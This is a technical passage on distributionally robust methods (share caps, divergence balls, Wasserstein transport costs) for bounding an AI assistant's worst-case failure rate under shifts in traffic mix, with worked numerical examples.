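The cap needs to apply to categories, not individual test results. If the developer let the weight of each result rise eightfold, the worst case would raise the weight of every recorded failure eightfold and always return 13.7. Duchi and colleagues warn about this problem in training, where a method that reweights individual results may simply give extra weight to every misclassified example. Such a method can also guard against groups that look bad because of random noise rather than a high expected loss.

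### Worst subpopulations without fixed categories

For attributes with no natural boundaries, Li and colleagues put the predictions of their fitted model into the same formula. They define a subpopulation of size α as any part of the reference population, whatever its shape, that makes up at least a fraction α of the whole. To correct for errors in the fit, they add the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the subpopulation that is worst according to the fitted model.

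To use all the data, the method holds out each part in turn for evaluation and averages the results. Under technical conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even if the fitted model improves more slowly. But the error bounds also grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving the size of the subpopulation doubles them for the same amount of data. This is a serious drawback when failures are already rare.

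Li and colleagues used the warfarin data, which covers 4,788 patients, to compare linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees for predicting the dose, over a range of subpopulation sizes. They suggest a size of 5% for someone who wants good performance for patients of every race aged 50 or over, because the smallest such group makes up 5% of the data. All four models, including the simplest, did about equally well, even on the worst 5%. But the average loss in that worst 5% was up to six times the overall average, compared with a theoretical maximum of 20 times for a subpopulation of that size.

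Matching α to the smallest group, chemistry, would be very demanding in the running example. Chemistry makes up 0.5% of traffic, so α would be 0.5%. This corresponds to a cap of 200, and the worst-case failure rate is again the worst category's rate.

A second experiment tested whether the method could be used to choose between models before a change in the data. Four models classified satellite images into 62 types of land use, with nearly the same accuracy on images from before 2014, between 59% and 61%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. But CLIP WiSE-FT, a model adapted from one trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, did best on the worst-subpopulation estimates, and its advantage grew as the subpopulations became smaller.

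| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Loss on African images, 2016–2018 | Accuracy on African images, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

CLIP WiSE-FT did best on the later images, narrowly on average and by a wide margin in Africa, the region with the lowest accuracy. This is good evidence that the worst-subpopulation loss can detect a weakness that doesn't show up in the average. It is weaker evidence that the method bounds later losses, because the images themselves may have changed between the two periods, as well as the mix of regions. The experiment also compared only four models, all of which failed on about 40% of the earlier images, so it provides little evidence about failures that occur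 a few times per million.

Instead of choosing α, the developer can start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst average stays acceptable. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. A smaller certificate is better because the model performs acceptably even on small groups. In the running example it is about 16% of traffic, equivalent to a cap of about 6.4.

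This certificate covers arbitrary subpopulations, including ones that no plausible change in traffic would produce. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may therefore be too conservative when some attribute values are naturally closer together than others.

### Limits on totals and averages

A developer may know more about combinations of categories than about each category's growth. For example, health and chemistry questions might come largely from the same students, whose number the developer can estimate. A *moment constraint* uses this kind of knowledge by limiting an average over the traffic:

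w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_K a_K ≤ b

The number a_k describes category k, and b is the limit. Setting a_k to 1 for health and chemistry and to 0 for all other categories limits the combined share of health and chemistry. Setting a_k to the mean length of conversations in category k limits the mean length over all traffic. Both the constraints and the overall failure rate are linear in the shares, so finding the worst case is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve.

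Suppose the developer believes that chemistry will make up at most 2% of traffic, health and chemistry together at most 8%, and coding at most 30%. The worst mix has 2% chemistry, 6% health, 30% coding and 62% writing:

0.02 × 200 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 5.0 per million

This is half the limit, even though the constraints allow chemistry's share to quadruple. A cap of 4 on every category gave 6.4, mainly because it let health's share reach 18%.

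The solver also returns a *dual price* for each constraint, which is how much the worst-case rate would rise if the developer loosened that constraint slightly.

| Limit | Increase in worst-case rate per extra percentage point (per million) |
|---|---|
| Chemistry at most 2% | 1.90 |
| Health and chemistry together at most 8% | 0.098 |
| Coding at most 30% | 0.008 |

Raising the chemistry limit by one percentage point lets chemistry displace a point of health, because their combined share is also limited. The worst-case rate then rises by 1% of the difference between 200 and 10 per million. Raising the combined limit lets health displace writing, and raising the coding limit lets coding displace writing. A large error in the coding limit would do little harm, since doubling it to 60% would add only 0.24 per million, while raising the chemistry limit from 2% to 3% would add 1.9. Any research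 into future traffic should therefore start with the chemistry limit.

A constraint with slack at the worst mix has a shadow price of zero. For example, if the developer also required writing to stay below 70%, the worst-case rate would remain 5.0. A shadow price applies only while the same constraints determine the worst-case rate. The shadow price of 1.90 holds until the chemistry limit reaches 8%. At that point, chemistry would fill the combined allowance, and there would be no health questions left to displace.

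The limits' dual values, meaning how much the worst-case failure rate rises for each percentage point added to a limit, also let a reader check the answer without running a solver. The base rate is 0.2 per million, the failure rate of writing, which fills the remaining traffic. Multiplying each limit in percentage points by its dual value and adding the results to the base rate gives 0.2 + 2 × 1.90 + 8 × 0.098 + 30 × 0.008 = 5.0 per million. No mix within the limits can exceed this total, because each category's failure rate is at most the base rate plus 100 times the sum of the dual values of the limits that apply to it.

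Constraints on the mean of a feature such as conversation length can help when failures occur mainly in long conversations, because they also limit the share of long conversations. By Markov's inequality, if a non-negative quantity has a mean of at most m, the probability that it is at least a is no more than m/a, for any positive a. For example, if conversations average at most 4 messages, no more than a tenth of them can have 40 or more. This limit is often loose, because it is reached only if all the other conversations have no messages.

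Past traffic can supply some of the limits. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, describe sets of distributions with uncertain means and covariances, and derive a confidence region for both from historical data. They also show that many of these worst-case problems can be solved efficiently. If the random quantity records which category a request belongs to, its mean is the mix, so a confidence region for the mean is an ambiguity set of mixes. But this region reflects only uncertainty about the traffic that produced the data. After millions of logged requests it would be very small, even though the mix could still change next month.

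## Mixes within a divergence of the reference mix

With share limits, the developer must judge how much each category could grow. A divergence instead measures how far the whole mix has moved from the reference mix, as a single number. The ambiguity set, often called a ball, contains every mix whose divergence from the reference mix is at most some radius ρ.

An *f-divergence* compares two mixes through their share ratios. Let r_k = w_k / w0_k be category k's share ratio, and choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Then

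D_f(w, w0) = w0_1 f(r_1) + w0_2 f(r_2) + … + w0_K f(r_K)

The function f assigns a penalty to each share ratio, and the divergence is the average penalty over the reference mix. A category whose share doesn't change has zero penalty. The three most common choices of f differ mainly in how heavily they penalize large ratios.

| Divergence | Cost f(r) | Formula for mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the distance between r and 1 | half the sum of the absolute changes in share |
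| Chi-square | (r − 1)² | sum of (w_k − w0_k)² / w0_k |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | r ln r − r + 1 | sum of w_k ln(w_k / w0_k) |

Total variation is the fraction of traffic that has to change category to turn one mix into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two mixes' category shares. Some definitions use a different constant factor. For example, *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) omits the half, which doubles every value.

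### The divergence of an observed change

For a sense of scale, Anthropic observed coursework fall from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai traffic between November and February, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% and work stayed at about 46%.

- Total variation is half of 0.07 + 0.07, or 0.07.
- Chi-square is 0.07² / 0.35 + 0.07² / 0.19, or 0.040 (0.0398 before rounding).
- KL is 0.42 ln(0.42 / 0.35) + 0.12 ln(0.12 / 0.19), or 0.021 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (0.0214 before rounding).

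The Decoder reports that work's share fell from 46% to 45%, but the rounded February shares then add up to 99%. Rescaling them to 100% would give a total variation of 0.074 and a chi-square of 0.041, so the choice hardly matters. A bigger caveat is that the figures compare two single weeks, since each of Anthropic's earlier reports drew on a seven-day sample, according to a later Anthropic report (2026).

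These three values can serve as illustrative radii for the running example, but this assumes they apply to its five categories. They probably understate the change, because dividing the same conversations into finer categories can never lower an f-divergence.

### The worst mix for each divergence

The three radii describe the same change in traffic, but they lead to quite different worst cases.

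| Traffic category | Reference mix | Worst mix, chi-square 0.040 | Worst mix, KL 0.021 | Worst mix, total variation 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 50% | 48.9% | 48.7% | 43% |
| Writing | 30% | 29.4% | 29.3% | 30% |
| Coding | 15% | 14.9% | 14.7% | 15% |
| Health | 4.5% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Laboratory chemistry | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Overall rate (per million) | 1.71 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 |

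For chi-square, write each new share as w_k = w0_k (1 + h_k), where h_k is the category's relative growth. The reference average of h_k must be zero, because the shares still sum to one, and the reference average of h_k² can be at most ρ. The increase in the overall rate is the reference average of h_k × (p_k − p(w0)). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √ρ × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the category failure rates, weighted by the reference mix. The worst-case rate is therefore

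p(w0) + √ρ × σ = 1.71 + 0.199 × 14.2 = 4.5 per million

The mix that reaches it has h_k = √ρ × (p_k − p(w0)) / σ, so each category grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its failure rate lies from the average. The formula holds as long as no share turns negative. In the example, it holds up to a radius of about 78, where the share of everyday questions reaches zero.

The growth in chemistry's share of traffic accounts for 97% of the radius. The worst-case rate exceeds the reference mix's rate by an amount proportional to the square root of the radius, so doubling the radius would raise the worst-case rate only from 4.5 to 5.7.

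For KL, the worst mix multiplies each category's reference share by an exponential in its failure rate and then rescales the shares to sum to one:

w_k is proportional to w0_k × exp(t × p_k)

This comes from maximizing the overall rate minus a penalty λ times the divergence. At the best mix, shifting a little traffic between two categories doesn't improve that difference, so p_k − λ ln r_k must be the same for every category. Solving for r_k gives the exponential, with t = 1/λ. The developer raises t until the divergence reaches the radius, which happens here at about t = 0.0083 with rates in failures per million. This multiplies chemistry's share by 5.2 and health's by 1.09, and the rescaling then reduces every share by 2.7%.

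For small changes in the mix, KL is about half of chi-square, so a KL radius of 0.021 and a chi-square radius of 0.040 would give nearly the same answer. The answers differ here because chemistry increases fivefold, and for a change that large, KL is much less than half of chi-square.

Every percentage point moved adds the same amount to the total variation distance, whatever the size of the category that gains it. The worst mix moves all seven points from the safest category to the one with the highest failure rate. This is the earlier mix with fifteen times as much chemistry, and its failure rate is 15.7 per million.

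### A general formula and a short algorithm

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, showed that linear optimization problems with this kind of uncertainty remain tractable for most of the usual choices of f. For a finished system, the worst-case rate has a dual formula, which replaces the search over mixes with a search over two numbers:

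worst-case rate = the minimum over λ > 0 and η of [ η + λρ + λ × the reference average of f*((p_k − η) / λ) ]

Here f*(s) is the *convex conjugate* of f, the largest value of s × r − f(r) over all r ≥ 0. The definition implies that s × r ≤ f(r) + f*(s) for any s and r. Setting s = (p_k − η) / λ, multiplying by λ and averaging over the reference mix gives

p(w) − η ≤ λ × D_f(w, w0) + λ × the reference average of f*((p_k − η) / λ)

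The divergence is at most ρ, so every choice of λ and η gives an upper bound on the worst-case rate. The lowest of these bounds equals that rate.

For KL, f*(s) = e^s − 1, and solving for the best η leaves only λ to find:

worst-case rate = the minimum over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ ln(the reference average of exp(p_k / λ)) ]

With λ = 120 this gives 5.8 per million. A poor choice such as λ = 200 gives 6.7, which is still a correct bound. The best λ also shows how sensitive the worst-case rate is to the KL radius. Adding 0.001 to the radius raises the rate by about 0.12 per million.

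When f has a smooth curve, as for chi-square and KL, the developer can also find the worst mix itself:

1. Pick a trial value of λ.
2. For each category, find the share ratio r ≥ 0 that maximizes r × (p_k − η) − λ f(r), choosing η so that the new shares sum to one.
3. Calculate the divergence of the resulting mix. If it exceeds the radius, raise λ. If it falls short, lower λ.
4. Repeat until the divergence matches the radius, then calculate the overall rate.

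If the divergence stays below the radius no matter how small λ gets, the ball contains the chemistry-only mix, and the worst-case failure rate is the rate for the worst category. This requires a radius of at least 199 for chi-square or 5.3 for KL. The developer doesn't need the algorithm for total variation, because they can move share directly from the safest categories to the worst one.

### Why the ball belongs on the mix

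A developer could skip the categories and put the ball around the distribution of individual requests. Failure is then a single event with a probability of 1.71 per million, and nothing else about the requests matters. This is the same calculation with two categories, one of requests that always fail and one of requests that never do. For chi-square, the worst-case rate is

1.71 × 10⁻⁶ + √(0.0398 × 1.71 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.00026, or about 260 per million

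The KL radius gives a bound of about 3,300 failures per million, and the total variation radius gives about 70,000. All three bounds exceed the worst-category rate of 200 per million, so they are less informative than the bound that allows every mix of the five categories.

The ball on requests contains every change that the ball on the mix allows, plus shifts within categories that make failing requests more common. It contains the mix changes because, when each category keeps the same composition, every request's probability is multiplied by the ratio of its category's new share to its old share, and the divergence is the same whether measured on requests or on the mix. In the chi-square worst case, failing requests become about 150 times as common, while all others stay almost exactly as common as before.

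Using finer categories moves the answer from one kind of ball towards the other. If the developer splits chemistry, as before, into requests for synthesis procedures and other chemistry questions, and keeps the same radii, the worst-case rate rises from 4.5 to 10.6 for chi-square, from 5.8 to about 21 for KL, and from 15.7 to 141 for total variation. A radius is therefore meaningful only for a particular division of the traffic.

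If the developer cut every category failure rate a hundredfold, the worst-case rate over a ball of mixes, or any other fixed set of mixes, would also fall a hundredfold. With the ball on requests instead, the worst-case rate would fall only to 26 per million for chi-square and 2,000 per million for KL, and would stay at about 70,000 per million for total variation.

The smaller bound relies on the stable-rate assumption, so a developer who doubts it needs a separate allowance for within-category shift. But a ball around the whole distribution is a crude allowance, because it lets everything change at once. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw this with a diagnostic model. When they let all the patient features shift, the worst case had a very different age distribution from the original data, but the ages stayed the same when they let only doctors' test ordering shift.

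### How rare events respond to the radius

To see why the results differ so much, consider any event with a small reference probability p. It could be a failure, or a request belonging to a rare category. The worst distribution multiplies the event's probability by some factor b and shrinks everything else evenly. Birghila and colleagues derive the equation that b must satisfy for a smooth f:

p × f(b) + (1 − p) × f((1 − bp) / (1 − p)) = ρ

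For chi-square and KL, the second term is close to zero when p is tiny, because the rest of the mix shrinks only slightly. This leaves p × f(b) ≈ ρ.

- For chi-square, f(b) is about b², so b is about √(ρ / p) and the worst-case probability is about √(ρp). Making the event 100 times rarer lowers the bound tenfold.
- For KL, f(b) is about b × (ln b − 1), so the worst-case probability is about ρ / (ln b − 1). It falls only with the logarithm of b, so making the event 100 times rarer may not even halve it.
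- For total variation, a direct calculation gives p + ρ, which never drops below ρ however rare the event is.

These differences also matter when the divergence limits how far the mix can move from the reference mix. Suppose a new category has a reference share of 0.005%, a hundredth of chemistry's. At the illustrative radii, its share could rise to 0.15% under chi-square, 0.57% under KL and 7.0% under total variation.

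Birghila and colleagues studied the same problem for heavy-tailed quantities, such as insurance claims, where the chance of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to x^(−β). If β = 2, exceeding a threshold ten times higher is 100 times rarer. The worst case within a chi-square ball halves β, so it is only ten times rarer. Within a KL ball, the worst-case chance falls in proportion to 1 / ln x, so raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers that chance by only a quarter, and β affects only the constant factor.

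The worst case can be less extreme if f grows quickly enough. Birghila and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed model to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims and estimated β at 2.03. They then used a divergence whose f grows like r^2.86, faster than chi-square's, and estimated a radius of 0.01 from the data. The worst-case tail was only slightly more conservative than the ordinary 95% confidence interval.

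### Rényi divergences

*Rényi divergences* let the developer choose how heavily to penalize large share ratios. In the scaling that Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, use, the divergence of order α > 1 is

R_α(w, w0) = ln(the reference average of r_k^α) / (α(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, R_α approaches the KL divergence. At α = 2, R_α is ½ ln(1 + chi-square), so limiting R_α is equivalent to limiting chi-square. As α goes to infinity, α × R_α approaches the logarithm of the largest share ratio, so a ball of infinite order caps the growth of every category's share at the same factor.

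KL is the average of ln r_k over the new mix. That average can stay small while a tiny category grows enormously, because the category still carries little weight and the logarithm compresses its ratio. A Rényi divergence instead depends on the average of a power of the ratio, which a single very large ratio can dominate. Birrell and colleagues use this to bound the new probability of an event A:

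new probability of A ≤ (reference probability of A)^((α − 1)/α) × exp((α − 1) × R_α)

The exponent is 1/2 for order 2, 3/4 for order 4, and approaches 1 as the order increases, so higher-order bounds follow the reference probability more closely. For a given order, the inequality can still be loose when the radius is small. At order 2, it gives about 1,300 per million for the ball on requests, while the exact value is 260.

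The following table sets each radius to the value for the observed Claude.ai change and then calculates the exact worst case.

| Divergence | Ball on the mix (per million) | Ball on requests (per million) | Ball on requests, system 100 times safer (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 15.7 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| KL (order 1) | 5.8 | 3,300 | 2,000 |
| Chi-square (order 2) | 4.5 | 260 | 26 |
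| Rényi, order 4 | 3.4 | 32 | 1.0 |
| Largest share ratio (infinite order) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.021 |

The lower figures require a stronger assumption. At infinite order, the developer assumes that no category grows by more than a fifth, because personal use grew by that much on Claude.ai. That growth is weak evidence about a category as small as chemistry. The ball on requests requires the same assumption for every kind of request, including the ones that fail.

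Birrell and colleagues also consider a cap on ratios too restrictive for many problems. One example is their model of battery lifetimes, fitted to 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. A cap would require the probability of very early failure to approach zero at least as fast as it does in the fitted model, but the data can hardly show how fast it does so. They instead limit many orders at once by specifying how much of the reference distribution may have a ratio above each level. A developer could similarly assume that the categories that grow more than fivefold together make up at most 1% of reference traffic, and that those that grow more than twentyfold make up at most 0.1%.

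Birrell and colleagues compared Rényi and KL bounds for several kinds of ambiguity set and found that KL bounds were tighter for common events, while each Rényi bound was tighter once events were rare enough. They recommend calculating both and using the lower one, which takes little extra work.

Rényi divergences and f-divergences do not depend on what the categories contain. If requests for haiku made up 0.5% of traffic, an eightfold increase in them would produce exactly the same divergence as an eightfold increase in chemistry requests. A divergence also treats a shift from health to chemistry, where the requests may come from the same students, like a shift between unrelated topics.

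### Separate limits for rare categories

A developer can limit the shares of rare categories directly instead of relying on a divergence. Caunhye and Alem (2021) do this for disaster relief planning in *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling*. They divide past events into common and rare ones, limit the f-divergence between the common events' probabilities and their estimates, and put explicit bounds on the total probability of the rare events. In a case study with 18 years of Brazilian flood and landslide data, they report better decisions than with several standard methods, including one that used an f-divergence for all events. They attribute the improvement to less over-preparation for rare disasters.

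Their way of setting the bounds doesn't suit traffic. They argue that just choosing a low limit is arbitrary, and derive one by modelling the number of rare events as a Poisson variable with an uncertain mean. With one rare category and four common ones, their upper limit would be e^(−1), or 37% of traffic, which also exceeds the 20% maximum their method allows in this case. The developer therefore has to justify a limit on chemistry's share of traffic another way, such as from the number of users who study it or from limits on requests per account.

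Suppose the developer limits chemistry to 4% of traffic and keeps the mix of the other four categories within a chi-square divergence of 0.040 from their reference mix. Without chemistry, the reference average is 0.71 per million and the standard deviation is 2.04. The worst-case rate for the other four categories is 0.71 + 0.199 × 2.04, or 1.12 per million, and the overall worst case is

0.04 × 200 + 0.96 × 1.12 = 9.1 per million

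This rate is a little below the limit of 10. When chemistry grew to 4% and the other categories shrank in proportion, the rate was 8.7, so uncertainty about the other four categories adds only 0.4. In the worst mix, health nearly doubles, from 4.5% to 8.3% of traffic. In the single chi-square ball it reached 5.0%, because the increase in chemistry used almost the whole radius.

The choice of divergence now matters far less. The KL radius of 0.021 also gives 9.1 per million, and the total variation radius of 0.07 gives 9.4, whereas the same radii on the full mix gave results from 4.5 to 15.7. The limit on chemistry matters much more, since lowering it from 4% to 2% would reduce the chi-square result from 9.1 to 5.1 per million.

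## Mixes within a transport distance of the reference mix

Divergences do not account for which categories resemble each other, so they can be larger for a likely change than for an unlikely one. If chemistry gains one percentage point of traffic, chi-square is 0.022 when the point comes from health and 0.020 when it comes from writing, only because health is the smaller category.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the problem with a greyscale image from a device that loses some contrast. They compare its histogram of grey levels with those of the true image and of a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the observed histogram that contains the true image also contains the dark one. A Wasserstein distance, which measures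 how far the grey levels must shift, is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one.

### Moving share at a cost

The *Wasserstein distance* between two mixes is the least cost of moving share between categories to turn one mix into the other. The developer first sets a table of costs c_ij, the cost per unit of share moved from category i to category j. Share that stays in its category costs nothing. A transport plan lists the amounts m_ij that start in category i and end in category j, and its total cost is the sum of c_ij × m_ij.

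The ambiguity set contains every mix whose distance from the reference mix is at most the radius ρ, which acts as a budget for movement. The worst-case rate is the solution of a linear program over the amounts moved:

maximize the sum over all i and j of m_ij × p_j

subject to

- the sum over j of m_ij = w0_i for every category i
- the sum over all i and j of c_ij × m_ij ≤ ρ
- m_ij ≥ 0 for all i and j

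The first constraint makes the plan account for all the reference traffic. The new share of category j is the total amount the plan assigns to it, the sum over i of m_ij. With five categories, there are only 25 amounts to find.

In the running example, suppose that share moved to chemistry travels a distance of 1 from health, 2 from coding, and 4 from either everyday questions or writing. Every other move between categories covers a distance of at least 1. The distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third category is never shorter than the direct move.

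| Source of the share moved to chemistry | Cost per unit of share | Increase in the overall rate per unit of share (per million) | Increase per unit of cost (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 190 | 190 |
| Coding | 2 | 199 | 99.5 |
| Everyday questions | 4 | 199.9 | 50.0 |
| Writing | 4 | 199.8 | 50.0 |

Moves to any other category add less than 10 per million per unit of cost, so the worst-case plan spends its whole budget on chemistry, starting at the top of the table. With a budget of 0.07, moving all the health traffic costs 0.045. The remaining 0.025 pays for moving 1.25 percentage points of coding. The worst-case rate is

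1.71 + 0.045 × 190 + 0.0125 × 199 = 12.7 per million

Chemistry then makes up 6.25% of traffic and coding 13.75%, while everyday questions and writing keep their shares. Gao and Kleywegt show that when the reference is made of separate data points, there is a worst case that splits the weight of at most one of them, and the plan here splits only coding.

Health questions are very unlikely to disappear from a general assistant's traffic, so the developer can add limits on each category's share to the same linear program. If health must keep at least half its share in the reference mix, the worst-case rate falls to 10.7 per million, which is still above the limit of 10.

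If every move costs 1, the cost of a plan is the share of traffic it moves, and the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. The same budget then gives the worst-case failure rate of 15.7 per million found earlier. No cost in the example is below 1, so the transport set lies inside that total variation ball, and its worst case can't be higher.

### The price of movement

The linear program has a dual with a single unknown, λ:

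worst-case rate = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + the sum over i of w0_i × (the largest p_j − λ c_ij over all j) ]

Gao and Kleywegt, and independently Blanchet and Murthy in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), proved much more general versions of this result that also cover continuous distributions.

The number λ is a price per unit of movement, in failures per million. At a given price, the traffic in each category goes wherever the failure rate minus the price of getting there is highest, which may be where it already is. In the example the best price is 99.5. Health traffic then counts as 200 − 99.5 = 100.5 if it moves to chemistry and only 10 if it stays. Coding traffic counts as 1 either way, and the rest stays put. The total is

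0.07 × 99.5 + 0.045 × 100.5 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 1.00 = 12.7 per million

Any other price gives an upper bound. At a price of 190, no move adds more failures than 190 times its cost, so the formula gives 1.71 + 0.07 × 190 = 15.0. For any table of costs, if no move adds more than L failures per unit of cost, the worst-case rate exceeds the reference rate by at most L × ρ.

The optimal multiplier on the transport budget is also the rate at which the worst-case failure rate grows with the budget, so an extra 0.001 of budget adds about 0.1 per million. The multiplier falls as the budget uses up the traffic that adds the most failures per unit of transport distance.

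| Budget | Traffic that moves next | Price (per million) | Worst-case rate at the end of the range (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.045 | Health | 190 | 10.3 |
| 0.045 to 0.345 | Coding | 99.5 | 40.1 |
| 0.345 to 2.345 | Everyday questions | 50.0 | 140.1 |
| 2.345 to 3.545 | Writing | 50.0 | 200 |

Beyond 3.545 the price is zero, because the budget can already move all traffic to chemistry.

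### Categories with no reference traffic

Suppose the developer adds a feature that lets the assistant operate laboratory equipment. Nobody has used it yet, so its share of the reference mix is zero. The chi-square and KL divergences both divide by the reference share, so they are infinite for any mix that gives the new category a positive share. A ball of either kind around the reference mix therefore excludes every such mix, however large its radius.

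Some other divergences do allow new categories, but only the radius limits how much share a new category can gain. Under total variation with a radius of 0.07, all seven percentage points could go to the new category, however little it has in common with existing traffic. Gao and Kleywegt saw a similar effect in a simulated stocking problem with demand between 0 and 100. They used Burg entropy, which is KL with the two distributions swapped, and the worst case had a spike at a demand of exactly 100, which was especially large with only 50 observations. The Wasserstein worst case had a smoother tail.

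A transport set treats a new category like any other, as long as the table of distances between categories includes it. Suppose the new category is equipment control, and the distance to it is 1 from chemistry, 2 from health, 3 from coding and 5 from everyday questions or writing. The worst-case failure rate then depends on the failure rate that the developer assumes for equipment control.

| Assumed failure rate for equipment control (per million) | Its share in the worst mix | Worst-case rate (per million) |
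|---|---|---|
| 200 (same as chemistry) | 0% | 12.7 |
| 400 | 3.75% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.75% | 75.4 |
| 1,000,000 (always fails) | 3.75% | 37,500 |

The transport costs limit how much traffic could reach the new feature, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, so the developer has to write tests for it before anyone uses it. Uses that nobody has thought of still fall into the residual category.

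### Where the costs come from

The cost between two categories should reflect how easily traffic could shift from one to the other. A developer could start by using the typical distance between their requests' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. This is easy to compute, but similar wording is weak evidence that traffic will shift. Questions about cooking and about chemical synthesis may both read like recipes, yet few cooks will start asking about synthesis.

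The distance between two categories can also be the sum of weights for the attributes on which they differ, such as subject, language and type of user. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses weighted distances of this kind to train classifiers. The weights determine which shifts the method guards against.

Evidence about users is more direct. If a third of the people who ask health questions also ask chemistry questions, traffic can shift between the two topics just because those people change how often they ask about each. A developer about to merge its assistant with a study app for science students should also lower the transport cost of moving traffic to chemistry.

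A developer can also infer costs from past flows between categories. This is called inverse optimal transport, and it assumes that the observed movements were low-cost. *Inverse optimal transport* (2019) uses migration between countries as its example, and treats the reported numbers as noisy because different reports of the same flow can disagree widely. A developer usually has less data, since logs show each category's share from week to week but may not show who switched. *Estimating Latent Population Flows from Aggregated Data via Inversing Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport* (2022) addresses this case by alternating between estimating the hidden flows from the costs and the costs from the flows. One version builds the costs from a few known distance tables, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

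Whatever method the developer uses to infer transport costs from past flows, those costs describe ordinary use. They provide little information about a shift in traffic that has never happened, such as a sudden wave of people trying to extract dangerous instructions.

Moving share between categories doesn't describe the arrival of new users very well. If newcomers send only chemistry questions and existing users don't change, the other categories shrink in proportion, and most of the lost share comes from everyday questions and writing, at a transport cost of 4. Raising chemistry to 4% this way has a transport cost of 0.125, so the set with a budget of 0.07 excludes that mix, although it contains one with 6.25% chemistry. The bound of 12.7 still exceeds the mix's failure rate of 8.7, but the failure rate would exceed the bound if newcomers pushed chemistry above about 6%. *Learning from samples*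 (2025) extends inverse optimal transport to flows that don't conserve the total, which would suit a service that gains and loses users.

Blanchet and Murthy's dual holds for asymmetric costs, so moving from health to chemistry can cost less than moving back. This lets a developer use knowledge about the direction of a shift. With symmetric costs, a Wasserstein ball is better suited to a shift of known size and unknown direction. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found it preferable to another method of robust training for such shifts in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*.

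Setting the transport cost of a move to infinity forbids it. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits the fairness of classifiers, does this for any change to a case's group or label, so the group shares stay fixed and only the cases inside each group can change. A developer could use such a set to study within-category shift separately from changes in the mix.

### What happens if a cost is wrong

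Halving one cost at a time shows which ones the developer has to defend.

| Cost halved | Increase in the worst-case rate (per million) |
|---|---|
| Health to chemistry | 2.2 |
| Coding to chemistry | 2.9 |
| Everyday questions to chemistry | 0.01 |
| Writing to chemistry | 0.01 |
| All costs | 7.0 |

The worst-case rate depends most on the distance from coding, even though moving health traffic uses less of the budget per unit. The original budget is already enough to move all the health traffic, so a shorter distance from health only frees some budget for moving coding traffic. With a smaller budget of 0.02, the plan would move only health traffic, and halving the distance from health would raise the worst-case rate from 5.5 to 9.3.

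Costs between categories other than chemistry have no effect unless one falls below about 0.1, so the developer has to justify only four of the twenty costs.

Halving every distance has the same effect as doubling the budget. Each additional unit of budget raises the worst-case rate by no more than the one before, so doubling the budget at most doubles the increase over the reference rate. If no assumed distance is more than twice its true value, the true worst case in the example is therefore at most 1.71 + 2 × 11.04 = 23.8 per million.

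When colleagues disagree about the costs, the developer can use several cost tables. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a dual for sets with several costs, each with its own budget. Suppose a second table sets the cost at 1 from coding and 2 from health. Alone, it gives a worst-case rate of 15.6 per million. If a single plan must stay within a budget of 0.07 under both tables, the worst-case rate drops to 10.8 per million. That figure is valid only if both limits hold. If one table is right and nobody knows which, the developer should use the higher of the two separate results, 15.6.

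### Wasserstein balls on individual requests

A developer could instead put the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of individual requests, measuring distance by, say, the number of words that differ. Such a ball covers shifts inside categories and requests missing from the tests, so the developer doesn't need the stable-rate assumption. The worst-case distribution replaces harmless requests with failing ones, starting with those that need the smallest change. Blanchet and Murthy show that, under mild conditions, the worst-case probability of failure equals the probability, under the reference distribution, that a request is within a certain distance of a failing one. The budget determines that distance.

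Suppose that each request either always fails or never does, and that every harmless request is ten words away from the nearest failing one. A budget of one changed word per 10,000 requests can turn 10 requests per million into failures. Added to the existing 1.71, this gives a bound of 11.7 per million. Cutting the existing failure rate 100-fold would lower the bound only to 10.0. Doubling the distance instead would lower it to 6.7.

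Birghila and colleagues found the same insensitivity for heavy-tailed quantities. When the transport cost is ordinary distance, the worst-case chance of exceeding a large value x is close to the radius divided by x. Raising x tenfold therefore cuts the worst-case chance about tenfold, whether the reference chance falls 100-fold or 1,000-fold.

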